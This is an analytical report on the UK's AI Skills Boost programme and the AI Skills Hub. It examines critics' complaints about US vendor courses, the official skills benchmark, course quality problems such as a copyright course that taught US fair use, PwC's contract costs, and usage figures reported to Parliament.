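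The government's reply conceded more than its later actions suggest. Clark (2025) agreed that preparing the country for AI "requires more than technical training" and said that people needed independent opportunities to learn. She wrote that her department was exploring how to expand teaching developed by civil society and universities. Her examples included scholarships and conversion courses for future specialists, as well as the research programmes BRAID and Responsible AI UK, which the letter had already praised. She promised no money, and the meeting she offered never took place. Five months later the government launched 14 foundation courses, all from industry.

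A second letter was still being drafted when the Computer Weekly article appeared. According to Davies, who described it as an update of the first, it was open for signature on the We and AI blog by 14 February 2026. Its title asked for AI literacy for "all people", where the first had said "all citizens". Carmi and colleagues summarised its request in nearly the same words as before, adding that local British organisations should help to run the programmes. Ministers do not appear to have published a reply.

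### The benchmark and what it leaves out

Someone who knew the official benchmark only from Smith's blog post would think it less critical than it is. He listed four skills. Skills England's *AI foundation skills for work benchmark* (2026) has six, in three pairs:

- Technical: writing clear instructions for AI tools, and using the tools for routine tasks
- Non-technical: using simple software that automates work, and adjusting a tool's settings
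- Responsible and ethical: understanding the risks and consequences of using AI, and analysing information with it

Smith reduced the last of these to reading trends from dashboards, but in the benchmark it includes checking AI outputs for accuracy and spotting errors. Skills England also says that understanding the risks helps people decide when to rely on AI and when to use their own judgement. So the benchmark does raise the question of whether a task needs AI, which Carmi and colleagues thought the courses had missed. But it spends only one sentence on this, and a course could easily cover it just as briefly.

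The benchmark includes much less on the wider effects of AI. The phrase "risks and consequences" could cover bias, energy use, job losses or monitoring by employers, but the explanation below it names only inaccuracy and refers generally to safe and secure use. A company could therefore omit those other topics and still claim to have covered the skill. This matters because industry partners are using the benchmark to create the courses, according to Skills England's *AI foundation skills for work* (2026).

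Skills England also presents greater use of AI as the purpose of the training. It says the technical skills make people feel confident, "meaning they are more likely to use AI in work". By that standard, a course falls short when a learner finishes it and sensibly decides that AI is no help in her job.

A broader list for workers already exists, and DSIT helped to produce it. The *AI embedded Essential Digital Skills Framework* from FutureDotNow, a coalition of industry leaders, sets out 25 tasks that everyone should be able to do at work. Its examples of useful tools include Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT, but under the framework, workers should also understand how AI works and when it is suitable, and recognise its effects on fairness, the environment and human rights.

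| Subject | Skills England's benchmark | FutureDotNow's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Risks of using AI | Yes | Yes |
| When to use AI and when not to | Yes, briefly | Yes |
| How AI works | No | Yes, the basic principles |
| Bias, environment and human rights | Not named | Yes, all three |
| Control over personal data | Privacy settings | Privacy settings, AI training data and opting out of personalisation |
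| Negotiating how an employer uses AI | No | No |
| Declining to use AI at work | No | No |

The middle rows are the most useful to the critics because they show that social and environmental questions fit into an ordinary list of workplace skills. The last two rows contain the critics' most distinctive demands, which neither official nor industry bodies have taken up.

### What the government's own review asked for

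DSIT published Procter's review on the day of the January launch. He had finished it by March 2025, so he was not assessing AI Skills Boost, and the government says his conclusions are not its policy. He read 176 publications and concluded that people need to understand "the broader implications of using AI" at work and in everyday life, as well as the technical side. He also discussed an earlier draft framework, written for DSIT, in which the ordinary "AI citizen" could engage "meaningfully and critically" with the role of AI in their life and livelihood.

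Procter's most pointed criticism concerns algorithmic management, in which software allocates shifts, sets the pace of work or rates staff. It is common in the gig economy, which accounts for between 1.4% and 14.7% of UK employment, depending on the estimate, and it is spreading to more traditional workplaces. He found that official thinking about AI skills did not take account of what people need to know to protect themselves from its effects, and wrote that this had to change. The benchmark that Skills England published on the same day does not mention algorithmic management. Procter's criticism is the closest that the government's own research comes to the critics' point about negotiation.

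Another part of the project supports them less directly. The UK government's summary of the research describes most people as consumers of AI in daily life, meaning that they use products containing AI without giving the AI instructions. Carmi and colleagues dislike the word "consumers", but here it usefully describes how people encounter AI. If they mostly do so through search results, recommendations and customer service, a lesson in writing prompts prepares them for only a small part of the AI they use. A companion UK government study found that people across society would need critical thinking to cope with AI, and that most did not yet have the digital understanding this requires.

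Procter treats commercial courses as a reasonable option for employers, provided that somebody checks their quality, so he does not support the critics on who should do the teaching. He suggests that professional bodies such as the British Computer Society could set the standards. Many of his recommendations are about schools, where he wants properly trained teachers to cover AI within existing subjects. For adults he mainly wants lifelong learning, perhaps with incentives for employers to pay for it.

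People also disagree about how wider education would affect trust in AI. Montague-Hellen thinks the government wants people to understand AI so that they will trust it, but that the opposite often happens, because people who understand AI better may reject it for many purposes. She says librarians treat scepticism as a foundation for good decisions. The critics' own position has changed. The 2025 letter said, in language similar to the government's, that literacy would help in "building trust and unlocking the full potential of AI". By February 2026, Carmi and colleagues were writing that people were right to mistrust AI companies.

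Agreement that the public needs more than technical skills can hide this difference. The cross-party think tank Policy Connect called for community-driven training and local public engagement in *Digital literacy and inclusion critical to skilling individuals and businesses*, which announced a report whose sponsors included Microsoft UK. In the report, Policy Connect complained that "Terminator" headlines get in the way of making people as excited about AI as they once were about flight. It wanted stories that would create that excitement, which Carmi and colleagues would probably call advertising.

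### Whether the programme displaced anything

The argument that product training displaces critical AI literacy implies that there would be more critical AI literacy without the training. Carmi and colleagues make a similar claim, that the focus on practical skills "undermines" work on digital inclusion and media literacy, but they do not explain how. The programme could have this effect by taking money, official attention or course space that would otherwise have gone to critical AI literacy, and the evidence is different for each.

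The closest thing to displaced funding is a government fund for digital inclusion. *Artificial Intelligence*, on the Parallel Parliament website, republishes a written parliamentary answer stating that the fund supported 85 community-led projects in England. One of them, at Age UK Westminster, taught AI literacy to older people. The fund was due to end by 31 March 2026, two months after the free courses launched.

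Although the timing looks bad, officials seem to have settled the end date before the January expansion, since the answer still gave the programme's old target of 7.5 million workers. Nothing shows that the money went to AI Skills Boost, and the companies that made the foundation courses presumably paid for most of that work themselves. The government also had money for AI skills, having announced more than £200 million in June 2026 to encourage businesses to adopt AI, train workers and help young people into AI careers. Ministers could have spent a little of that on critical AI literacy, but they preferred other things and probably would have even if the 14 courses had never existed.

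The critics have a better case about ministerial attention, though it is circumstantial. While they waited for the meeting that Clark had offered, Kendall held an introductory meeting with Microsoft on 6 October 2025 and discussed AI infrastructure with the American cloud company CoreWeave on 21 October, according to DSIT's (2026) list of ministers' meetings. She did not speak only to large companies, as she also spoke to Stemettes, a social enterprise that encourages girls and young women into science and technology. A technology secretary would meet Microsoft with or without a training programme, and the list is not evidence that Kendall held these meetings instead of meeting the critics.

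Parliament has also tended to discuss AI skills as a question about work. The House of Commons' *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) records a July hearing at which Smith gave evidence. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, opened by asking whether workers had the skills for the country to thrive in the new economy. But the fate of the 2021 roadmap suggests that this emphasis is much older than AI Skills Boost. The programme's launch may even have brought the critics more attention than before, since it prompted two articles and a second letter.

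The evidence is strongest on course content. The benchmark sets out what courses should include, and it omits most of what the critics want. A 20-minute course has no room for extras, so it is likely to omit the same material. The UK government's later advice did little to change this. In June 2026 it published a guide for employers with six principles of good AI training: it should be practical, reachable, integrated, modular, expandable and sustainable. The guide avoids promoting particular tools or suppliers, which is an improvement, but its principles cover how to plan, deliver and update training.

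The UK had no national course in critical AI literacy for the new courses to replace, so "displaces" is the wrong word. Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia's essay had described the UK as first failing to provide public AI literacy, with people coming to rely on technology companies' materials as a result. That account is more convincing than the displacement argument, but critics can still reasonably worry that a government that has already announced "free AI training for all" may feel less need to pay for anything else.

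### How much to expect of a 20-minute course

The simplest reply to the critics is that nobody designed these courses as civic education. The benchmark's title includes the words "for work". In November 2025 a minister told the House of Lords that the AI Skills Hub was meant to fill skills gaps and improve the readiness of the workforce (Parallel Parliament, 2025). It would be as odd to criticise a short lesson on drafting emails with AI for omitting civic education as to criticise a first-aid course for omitting health policy.

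This reply works for individual courses but less well for the whole programme, which the government offered to every adult and compared with the founding of the Open University. In the same Lords exchange, the Conservative peer Lord Evans of Rainow also cited the Open University as a model for reaching the wider population. The Open University teaches philosophy and politics as well as job skills. Clark had already accepted that technical training was not enough. Several of the missing subjects are also about work. For example, a warehouse worker whose shifts are set by an algorithm more urgently needs to know how to challenge it than how to adjust a chatbot's tone.

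Ministers can also say that other public bodies cover the rest. Ofcom, the communications regulator, has a legal duty to promote media literacy, Scotland has its free course, and the research programmes in Clark's letter have developed teaching for particular groups. Carmi and colleagues themselves mention national work on digital inclusion and media literacy. But these efforts are scattered, and someone who finishes a foundation course may not hear of any of them. Adding a page of links to them at the end of each course would cost almost nothing.

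Another reply is that people have to use AI before they can criticise it well. Someone who has watched a chatbot invent a reference has learned something about trusting AI that a lecture might not teach. Montague-Hellen uses AI in her daily work, which improves her criticism. The framework by Ng and colleagues, adapted from Benjamin Bloom's classification of learning goals, also seems to support this view. It places using AI below evaluating it, and learners are supposed to master each step before the next.

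The ladder starts with knowing and understanding AI, but the benchmark does not include how AI works, so by this framework the government's courses begin one step too high. Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia use the same ladder to argue that the public needs the bottom steps most, whether or not people go on to use the tools. However, the ladder sorts learning goals and does not show how adults learn in practice. Many people start using a tool first and wonder how it works later. To find out whether the badge leads to further learning or more critical use of AI, Skills England could ask a sample of holders six months later whether they had taken another course, caught an error in an AI's output, or decided against using AI for something.

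The skills the courses teach may also date quickly. Montague-Hellen points out that most people no longer need complicated prompts, because companies keep making their tools easier to use, and the government's own researchers expected the same. As that continues, the two technical skills at the top of the benchmark will matter less, while checking the results and deciding whether to use AI at all will matter more. That alone could lead Skills England to move towards the critics' position when it next revises the list, by adding FutureDotNow's tasks on how AI works and whom it affects.

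## What inspections of the courses and website found

In the weeks after the launch, journalists, designers and a few other people examined the AI Skills Hub. Most looked at the catalogue and web pages. Very few took a course, and none reviewed all 14 foundation courses, so there is much better evidence about what the site listed than about what people would learn from it.

Inspections of the courses and website found many problems, but several of the worst came from careless course selection and would have been just as bad if every supplier had been British.

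### Who made the foundation courses

The critics described the makers of the 14 courses as "exclusively" big US organisations training people on their own platforms, but neither the Computer Weekly article nor the one by Carmi and colleagues lists the courses in its text. Smith named only four makers: Accenture, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Wade (2026) listed one course from each of these four in *Free AI classes now open to every UK adult*, a launch-day guide for the personal finance company thinkmoney. The British firm Sage states that its own course is among the recommended foundation options and that learners can earn the badge.

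| Course | Maker | Where the maker is based |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction to Generative AI | Google | United States |
| Digital Skills: Artificial Intelligence | Accenture | Ireland |
| Getting started with AI | IBM | United States |
| Learn AI for Business Success | Microsoft and Founderz | United States and Spain |
| AI Fundamentals for Business | Sage | United Kingdom |

Wade did not make clear whether the Google, Accenture, IBM and Microsoft courses all carried the badge. They probably did, since Smith named the same companies. Sage's page has no date, so its course may have been added to the list after the critics wrote. If the course was listed from the start, the critics were wrong.

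Even without Sage, "exclusively" was too strong, because Accenture is based in Ireland and Founderz, an online business school from Barcelona, was also involved. The critics were still probably close to the truth, since they had looked at the list and The Independent named Amazon, Google and Microsoft as companies that had helped to build the courses. One Sage course would make the 14 courses mostly rather than entirely American, which hardly changes the argument about dependence.

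The wider site had some free British material. Patel (2026), in *AI Skills Hub risks ‘copy and paste of past failure’*, an article for the further education newspaper FE Week, mentioned a course on the mathematics of machine learning from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. Patel called it a beginners' course, but it was probably not one of the 14, because a mathematics course is unlikely to cover writing prompts and automating office tasks.

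### Which products the courses teach

The critics did not distinguish between who made a course and which product it teaches. Of the free courses that Patel and Wade listed, only Gemini for Google Workspace, which is about Google's assistant inside its office software, has a product in its title. Patel did not say whether it carried the badge. Google's Introduction to Generative AI, IBM's Getting started with AI and the course from Microsoft and Founderz have general titles, and Wade wrote that the courses covered the evolution of AI and prompt-writing as well as the use of tools. Titles are weak evidence of what a course teaches, though, because a general course can still use its maker's product in every exercise.

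Sage says its course uses practical business scenarios and covers when not to use AI. The page that recommends the course also advertises Sage's own AI, with a story about a food company that used it to chase invoices and got paid up to seven days faster. Sage is British, and it evidently has the same reason as American suppliers to combine training with marketing.

The one account of taking a course comes from Andrew Cherry, a technologist who tried one from Accenture and described it on Bluesky. The Irish journalist Elaine Burke summarised his posts in The Journal's *The government's new tech literacy platform needs some improvement*. Cherry spent more than 20 minutes registering and trying to open the course, which was supposed to take 20 minutes. He then found it sloppy, unhelpful and too focused on getting him to set up a ChatGPT account.

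This is a second-hand account of one man's experience. If he was right, the course supports the critics' worry about US products but doesn't fit their description of companies training people on their own platforms. Accenture doesn't make ChatGPT, and OpenAI, which does, was not one of the programme's partners at launch, so a rule against vendor training might not have covered this course.

Burke found a similar problem in a course without a company logo. The Irish government's AIready.ie, aimed mainly at older people, had exercises that began with instructions to log in to ChatGPT or Gemini. Burke tried it with her mother, who felt that the course was pushing her to open an account. The Irish department replied that it had used the two as recognisable examples and was not endorsing them. The idea for the course came from a council whose chair works for Microsoft Ireland, so it was not wholly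 independent of industry. Still, a British university or charity would face much the same choice, because beginners need an assistant to practise on and the best-known ones are American.

The courses also varied far more in length than the publicity about 20-minute lessons suggested. The Independent put the longest at nine hours. A course that long has time to explain how AI works and what rights people have at work, so lack of time is a good reason to leave these out of only the shortest courses.

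The official check against Skills England's benchmark did little to limit product training. The benchmark doesn't tie any of its six skills to a named product, so a company can cover them all using only its own assistant. It also sets no standard for how well a course must teach the skills, so a course could pass even if it were as poor as Cherry found his to be.

### Who charged for courses

FE Week's count is the most useful inspection of the catalogue, because it separates the big US companies from everyone else. Patel reported that the site listed more than 590 courses and that around 60% of them charged a fee. Microsoft, Google and Amazon were the main hosts, with 137 courses between them, and only four of those cost money. The rest of the picture follows by subtraction:

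| Provider | Courses | Paid | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Google and Amazon | 137 | 4 | 133 |
| Everyone else (estimate) | 453 | 350 | 103 |
| Whole catalogue (estimate) | 590 | 354 | 236 |

On these estimates, the three companies supplied 23% of the catalogue but 56% of the free courses. Other providers charged for around 77% of their courses. These results are approximate because FE Week gave round figures for both the catalogue's size and the share of paid courses. If the true paid share was between 57% and 63%, the three companies supplied between 52% and 61% of the free courses.

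The American share must have been even higher, because other US companies also offered free courses. For example, Mahad Kalam's blog post *The UK paid £4.1 million for a bookmarks site* includes a link from the programme's website to Salesforce's free lessons.

Most of the free courses were American, both among the 14 and in the wider catalogue, which supports the critics on dependence. The same figures weaken the ten's complaint that the site was a "deceptive funnel for paid commercial training providers", because almost none of the paid courses came from the three US companies that supplied so much of the free offer. If the government had dropped those three companies, it would have been left with about 103 free courses in a catalogue where more than three-quarters of the courses cost money.

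Some fees were reasonable, since the catalogue ran from 20-minute modules to full master's degrees, and Wade's guide told readers that more advanced courses might cost money. But people came to the site after hearing about free training. Sue Pember, policy lead at the adult education network HOLEX, told FE Week that the site asked people to pay within a few clicks, which could put off those who most needed help. HOLEX's members teach adults and presumably want some of the government's attention themselves, but anyone could check her description of the site by using it.

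A writer for EVinfo, a small website about electric cars and technology, tried the site's recommendation tool. After the writer answered some questions about skills and industry, the tool recommended a £750 masterclass in AI film-making and a £590 course in AI advertising. The writer concluded that the site had nothing like an introduction to AI, but it listed several that the tool had not recommended. This was a single test, but a tool meant to guide newcomers should have recommended an introductory course to a beginner.

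### Missing, old and overseas courses

The Telegraph looked at individual courses and found some that did not exist and others that nobody could complete. According to EVinfo's summary of the report, some were more than 20 years old, and some required people to attend workshops in rural Canada. The ten also complained in Computer Weekly about courses that were ten years old or did not exist, and called some "AI slop", meaning careless AI-generated material. Carmi and colleagues wrote only that the site "reportedly" had fake and missing courses.

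These reports show that the catalogue had bad entries but not how common they were. EVinfo's summary doesn't give the number of courses The Telegraph checked or the number that failed. In a catalogue of nearly 600, a few dead entries would be embarrassing, but dozens would suggest that nobody had checked. Age also matters more for some subjects than others. A course from before 2006 can't teach anyone to use a chatbot, but one on the underlying statistics might still be sound.

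These findings have little to do with American technology companies. Somebody either chose to list a workshop in rural Canada on a website for British workers or let software list it without checking. Choosing courses was also part of the work. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for DSIT in April 2026, told the House of Lords that the contract for the site covered research "to inform course curation and approach" (republished by Parallel Parliament). Consultancy.uk's *PwC named delivery partner for government's AI Skills Boost programme* (2026) reports that PwC described its catalogue as more than 660 "high-quality" courses. That count is higher than FE Week's 590 or the critics' 595, possibly because people counted on different dates.

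The ten critics pointed out that Skills England had benchmarked only 14 of the 595 courses, or 2.4%. The figure overstates the problem, because a benchmark for beginners is no use for judging a master's degree in machine learning. But the other 581 courses needed some kind of check, if only to confirm that they still existed. One person could open every link in a few days.

### The copyright course

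The best-documented error was in a one-hour course on AI and intellectual property, which taught "fair use" without explaining that it is a US legal doctrine. Under fair use, courts weigh four factors, including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market, to decide whether someone may use copyrighted work without permission. British law instead has "fair dealing", which allows copying only for listed purposes, such as private study, criticism or news reporting.

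Lovelace gave the fullest account in *UK government is embroiled in controversy over flagship AI training hub*. One page of the course taught that AI models might generate material "that falls within the realm of fair use". A British designer who relied on this could have published an AI-generated image believing that the four-part fair use test protected it, but no British court would apply that test. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns against AI companies' use of creative work without permission, spotted the mistake at the launch.

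The course that used the American doctrine came from VinciWorks, an e-learning firm based in London, rather than from an American company. Its marketing chief, Shmuli Goldberg, told Lovelace that VinciWorks had written the course for a global audience and not for the UK. He said the firm had no contract with the site, that nobody had consulted it, and that the site's owners had used its materials "without permission".

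Lovelace concluded that the government had infringed VinciWorks' intellectual property rights. That may depend on whether the site copied the course or only linked to it, and Goldberg mentioned both posting and linking. In either case, contacting VinciWorks before the launch could have prevented the dispute.

The critics generalised too much from this case. The ten wrote that many courses were not relevant to the UK, and Carmi and colleagues wrote of many inaccuracies about the British legal system. Both gave the copyright course as their only example. Other courses may well have had similar problems, given how little checking seems to have been done, but one example isn't enough to tell how many did.

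### The website's design and accessibility

Content Design London, a consultancy that specialises in writing for websites, invited people on LinkedIn to review the site together. Participants included staff of the BBC, Citizens Advice and the University of Manchester. These professionals gave their opinions, many after a quick look, but did not watch ordinary learners try to find a course, which would have been stronger evidence.

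Some of their findings are still easy to accept. One part of the page offered training to everyone and a later part offered it to UK workers, while the registration form had questions about sectors such as farming and construction. An important link looked like part of a picture. Pember had separately called the site hard to navigate, and Patel noted that visitors had to create an account to see the catalogue.

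The reviewers also listed ten errors on the page about AI Skills Boost, citing an old rule from government work that a page with ten errors goes back to its author. The list includes centred text, which makes a page harder to read, but also cheesy music in a video and a joke about whether a "mission" takes place in space, so the count doesn't measure how bad the page is.

Accessibility was a more serious failing, because the programme offers training to every adult. A reviewer from the University of Manchester noticed that the page had no proper heading structure. Blind people who use screen readers, which read a page aloud, often jump between headings to find what they need, so a page without proper headings can be much slower to use. Content Design London called the site's accessibility failures shameful but did not publish a full test. The stronger evidence is PwC's admission, reported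 by Kalam, that the site did not fully meet accessibility standards.

Content Design London's *The public deserves services that are useful, usable and safe* blamed the failures on a project that ran on "vibes instead of research and evidence". The consultancy then requested the evidence under freedom of information law. According to its article *What 6 FOI requests reveal about government campaign websites*, UK Research and Innovation replied that PwC had run workshops, focus groups and user testing, and promised a white paper with the details. The white paper had not appeared by the time of that article, which came after the August tender. The reply did not show that any disabled people had taken part in the research or testing.

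Content Design London wanted a single page with links to the 14 courses. This would have worked well for the foundation courses and kept beginners from coming across the £750 masterclass. It would not have replaced the catalogue of several hundred courses, which the consultancy barely discusses in its articles. A business looking for specialist training would still need a searchable catalogue of real courses.

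### What officials corrected

The copyright course disappeared from the site on the afternoon Lovelace asked DSIT about it. A spokesperson said the department had removed it temporarily for review "in line with our framework". VinciWorks also changed the course to make clear that fair use is a US doctrine. In its statement, DSIT addressed only that course and did not explain how it had passed the framework or say whether anyone would review the others.

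In April an MP asked how DSIT assessed outside providers of government-funded AI training. In an answer republished by Parallel Parliament, Narayan said the government monitored the courses it paid for, such as conversion courses and apprenticeships. He said the industry partners delivered their AI Skills Boost courses at no cost to the government. He did not mention any checks on the courses in the site's catalogue, most of which the government also did not pay for.

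The complaints reached the House of Lords on 13 July 2026, a week before the change of prime minister. A peer on the government's side said that most courses reportedly charged fees and that some were tied to particular products, and asked the minister to monitor quality with unions and education professionals. The minister agreed to look at quality, as Hansard's *Employment* (2026) records, but did not address the fees or product ties.

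DSIT's August tender for a replacement site went further than any of these replies. The new supplier must check the quality of courses and their providers, review content, keep the catalogue up to date and make the site accessible. Providers will be able to submit their own courses, which should prevent another case like VinciWorks. This will also bring in more marketing unless the supplier rejects some of it. If the supplier does all this well, it will fix most of the problems the inspectors found. However, the tender's summary includes no requirement for courses from independent providers or for training that covers several companies' products, so even a well-run site could still send most people who want free training to Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

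## What contracts and official answers show about cost and use

The government paid PwC about £4 million for the AI Skills Hub and, according to ministers, nothing for the industry partners' courses. Articles about AI Skills Boost also mention much larger sums, but these belong to other schemes. The number of people the programme has trained is harder to establish. Ministers publish how many courses have been finished and how many people have registered on the website, but they did not give a figure when MPs asked how many individuals had taken a course.

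### Which money pays for what

| Sum | What it pays for | Who gets most of the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| £4.15 million | PwC's contract for the AI Skills Hub | Users of the website |
| £187 million | TechFirst | School pupils, students and researchers |
| £27 million | TechLocal, a part of TechFirst | Local employers, universities and trainees |
| Over £200 million | The June 2026 package on AI adoption | Businesses |
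| Nothing | The partners' own courses | Learners, and the partners themselves |

The most confusing figure is the £187 million for TechFirst, which the UK government announced in June 2025. The government allocated £96.8 million to scholarships and master's places, £48.4 million to doctoral students, £24 million to secondary schools and £18 million to TechLocal. These add up to £187.2 million, which left nothing for adult courses. Carmi and colleagues wrote that the government had promised to "dedicate £187 million to AI training" and to work with big technology companies, which makes it sound as if the money was for the companies' courses. The two schemes are easy to confuse because the same press release announced TechFirst and the training partnership, and Microsoft, IBM and BT backed both.

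By January 2026 TechLocal had grown to £27 million over four years, although the total for TechFirst was still £187 million. TechLocal began as seed funding for local innovators and small businesses, but now pays for new AI degrees and traineeships and helps employers fill or create up to 1,000 tech jobs. Ministers announced the larger scheme on the same day as the free courses, and the OECD's *UK AI Skills Hub* (2026) treats it as part of the same expansion.

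The June 2026 money is a package of measures, though people sometimes call it a fund. It includes £100 million for BridgeAI, an Innovate UK programme that helps businesses adopt AI, and £53 million for new initiatives on adoption and innovation. Each AI Growth Zone, an area chosen for AI development, gets £5 million. The trade body techUK (2026), a partner in AI Skills Boost, also lists "£200 million through TechFirst", which includes training for 400,000 young people in the most disadvantaged schools. The package and the TechFirst money are each about £200 million and date from the same week, but neither funds the foundation courses.

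The government pays nothing for the partners' courses, so it can't withhold payment if one is poor. About all it can do is take away the badge or remove the course from the site.

### PwC's contract

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) received 11 bids for the website and signed a contract with PwC on 16 December 2024. According to UKRI's award notice, the contract is worth £4,148,645 before VAT, or nearly £5 million with it. That is 99.6% of the maximum UKRI had advertised, which was £4,166,666.67 before VAT, or exactly £5 million with it.

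The notice also mentions a possible extension of up to a year, but the wording is unclear: "There is an optional extension of up to one year included £822,522.00". If the £4.15 million includes this amount, the original term cost £3.3 million. If not, the full price with the extension is £4.97 million.

The second reading is more likely. UKRI's July 2024 tender set separate limits of £4,166,666.67 for the initial period and £833,333.33 for the extension, and each of PwC's two figures is slightly below one of them. In April 2026, about two weeks after the original term ended, Baroness Lloyd also told the House of Lords that the contract "has received £4 million".

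UKRI (2025) published a redacted copy of the contract, in which that term ends on 31 March 2026. The website kept running after that date, so UKRI presumably took up the extension. The contract required UKRI to give PwC at least a month's notice, so it would have decided by the end of February, when criticism of the site was at its height. If it did extend the contract, the public cost of the Hub will be closer to £5 million than to the £4.1 million critics quote.

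The ten critics wrote that the website cost £4.1 million. That is the correct size of the contract, but the contract also paid for other work. Baroness Lloyd's answer, on Parallel Parliament, lists research, outreach and support for businesses as well as building and maintaining the site. PwC UK said it had held more than 65 events in cities including Cardiff, Belfast and Bradford, and had consulted over 2,000 employers and learners. Her answer doesn't divide the £4 million between these activities, so it doesn't show whether the website itself was expensive.

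The maker of the copyright course said the site had used its materials without permission. In the contract, PwC had agreed to "obtain and at all times maintain all necessary licences and consents", and to work with reasonable skill and care. These standard terms don't settle whether the site needed permission, but they suggest that PwC, rather than an official at UKRI, was responsible for getting any that was needed.

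### From four industries to every adult

UKRI commissioned the Hub as part of BridgeAI, and meant it for businesses. It published the tender on 16 July 2024, less than two weeks after Labour came to power, so officials had probably drafted most of it under the previous government. It asked for help for "underperforming sectors" and for a "systematic archiving" of training providers and their material. When the site opened in June 2025, PwC's *Innovate UK Launches AI Skills Hub to turbocharge growth in critical industries* (2025) named the four industries it would start with:

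- agriculture and food processing
- construction
- creative
- transport, logistics and warehousing

This explains some of what visitors found odd in January. The registration form asked about farming and construction because the site had been for farmers and builders. Its tool recommended a £750 masterclass in AI film-making to a beginner, and the creative industries were one of the site's four original audiences. An archive for businesses can also reasonably include master's degrees and older technical courses, but that doesn't explain why the site listed courses that don't exist.

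The Hub and the training partnership were still separate two weeks before the launch. In an answer to MPs on 14 January 2026, published on Parallel Parliament, Kanishka Narayan described them as two initiatives the government had started the previous year. Ministers then seem to have given the site a new audience too quickly for anyone to rewrite it.

The ten critics complained of a "deceptive funnel" for paid training. Seven months earlier, PwC had said openly in its launch announcement that the Hub would open new markets for training providers and "create sales channels for AI technology partners". The critics were therefore right that selling was one of the Hub's purposes. If there was any deception, it came when the government used the same site to advertise free training for all.

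UKRI had also wanted the Hub to be "self-sustainable", presumably meaning that it would eventually run without public money. Paid courses make more sense on a site with that aim. The Hub does not seem to have achieved it, since the government now plans to fund its replacement until 2029.

BridgeAI has since changed in a way the critics should like. In June 2026 it received £100 million, which the UK government says is meant to match British companies with British AI. That is about 24 times the original value of PwC's contract, and unlike the courses, the funding could directly affect which products firms buy.

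### Whether the award needs an inquiry

PwC won the work in a competition that UKRI advertised openly. UKRI published its criteria in advance, allowed seven weeks for bids and received 11. None of the published documents suggests that it favoured PwC improperly.

The scoring criteria help to explain the price. Quality counted for 85% of the score and price for 15%. UKRI's notices don't give the formula for scoring price, but a common one gives the cheapest bid all the price marks and the others proportionally fewer. Under that formula, a rival charging half as much as PwC would have gained an advantage of only 7.5 marks out of 100, which PwC could have offset by scoring about nine percentage points higher on quality. Because the maximum budget was public and price counted for so little, firms had a strong incentive to bid close to the maximum and promise more.

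That is not improper, and it can be sensible when a cheap supplier might do the job badly. But buyers who pay for quality need to check that they got it. An audit of what PwC delivered would be more useful than an inquiry into why it won. It could compare the site's accessibility and the state of its catalogue with what PwC promised in its bid.

The change of audience is the only part of the award's history that might raise a legal question. Procurement law can require a new competition when a buyer changes a contract so much that other firms might have bid for it or won it. A firm that specialises in adult education might have ignored a tender for business training but wanted to build a site for every adult. However, PwC was still hired to build a catalogue of AI courses, and the £4 million in the April answer is no more than the original price. The case for a new competition looks weak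 without evidence from UKRI's files of a much larger change to the work.

### A million completions and 2,000 users

The government announced 1,001,147 completed courses on the day it launched its free offer. People finished all of these courses before the offer began, so the total can't measure demand for it.

Besides advanced courses and those taken by the partners' own staff, the total includes courses from One Big Thing, the civil service's annual training drive, according to the government's explainer. Britain has more than half a million civil servants, so these courses could be a significant share of the million. There is nothing wrong with including civil servants, who are workers too, but a reader who saw "one million courses" next to an offer to the public would be unlikely to realise that the government was counting its own employees' training towards its target.

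On the same day, PwC said that just over 2,000 people had registered and started learning in the seven months since the AI Skills Hub opened. Even if each of them had finished ten courses, that would be about 20,000 completions, or 2% of the total. Nearly all the completions must have happened outside the Hub, for instance on the companies' own platforms and in their own offices.

The companies might have provided much of this training without the programme. In June 2025 the head of Microsoft UK said his company was "training one million people with AI skills this year". If Microsoft alone was on course to do that, a million completions across 11 partners in about seven months is not obviously an increase. To show that the programme led to more training, the government would need each partner's figures from before June 2025, counted in the same way.

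The government has published no breakdown by partner or by course, citing commercial sensitivity, so nobody can test the main complaint about US companies. Google and Microsoft may account for most of the completions, or Barclays and BT may have trained many of their own staff. The government could publish one total for the American partners and another for the British ones, and count partners' employees separately from outsiders, without revealing any single company's figures.

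The count later rose to 1.7 million. Ministers announced this in June, but Enterprise Nation (2026), a small-business network that had just become a partner, dates it to April. If so, people completed about 700,000 courses in three months, a faster rate than before. The Hub gained about 64,000 registered users in that time, and each would have had to finish about 11 courses to account for the increase. Most of it more likely came through the partners again, perhaps including some that joined in January.

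### What ministers told Parliament

MPs and peers asked about the Hub several times between February and June 2026. The answers give the best available figures for its use:

| Date | Registered users | New users per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January 2026 | Just over 2,000 | – |
| 19 March 2026 | 55,952 | About 1,080 |
| 24 April 2026 | 65,965 | About 280 |

The January launch clearly worked as publicity. The number of users grew nearly thirtyfold in seven weeks, and a site that hardly anyone had visited became a real public service. The rate of sign-ups then fell by about three quarters. By late April the Hub had registered fewer than 100,000 people, under 1% of the 10 million target, and the contract had cost about £63 per registration. That is rather expensive for a registration, though it would be cheap for a finished course.

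One reason for the slowdown may be that small firms don't look to the government for this kind of help. In Enterprise Nation's survey of 1,320 small businesses, only 22% of owners said they would turn to the government for advice on technology, and most asked their accountant first. Enterprise Nation uses this finding to argue for its own role in the programme, but the finding fits the pattern of sign-ups and suggests that partners will keep reaching far more people than any official website.

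The peer whose question produced the March figure also asked how many registered users had completed a course through the site, and what proportion came from digitally excluded groups. Baroness Lloyd answered neither question and instead gave the programme's million completions, almost none of which could have come through the site.

An MP asked again on 21 April how many individuals had taken courses through the Hub. Narayan replied that there was no time to answer before Prorogation, the formal end of the parliamentary session (Parallel Parliament). The question was asked again in May, with a request to explain how the department counted. On 5 June, Narayan gave the April figure for registrations and the January figure for completions, and promised an update "shortly" (Parallel Parliament). The update, given at a government summit three days later, again counted courses rather than individuals.

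Officials may not have had the number. Patel found that many listings on the Hub sent people to the provider's own site. UKRI and PwC can see who registers, but they depend on the provider to tell them who finishes. The government could have required providers to report completions as a condition of listing a course.

Baroness Lloyd said the government would judge value for money using data on engagement and uptake, surveys of whether people's skills and employability have improved, and measures of time and money saved at work. These are sensible measures, but she presented them as future plans, and her answer included no results.

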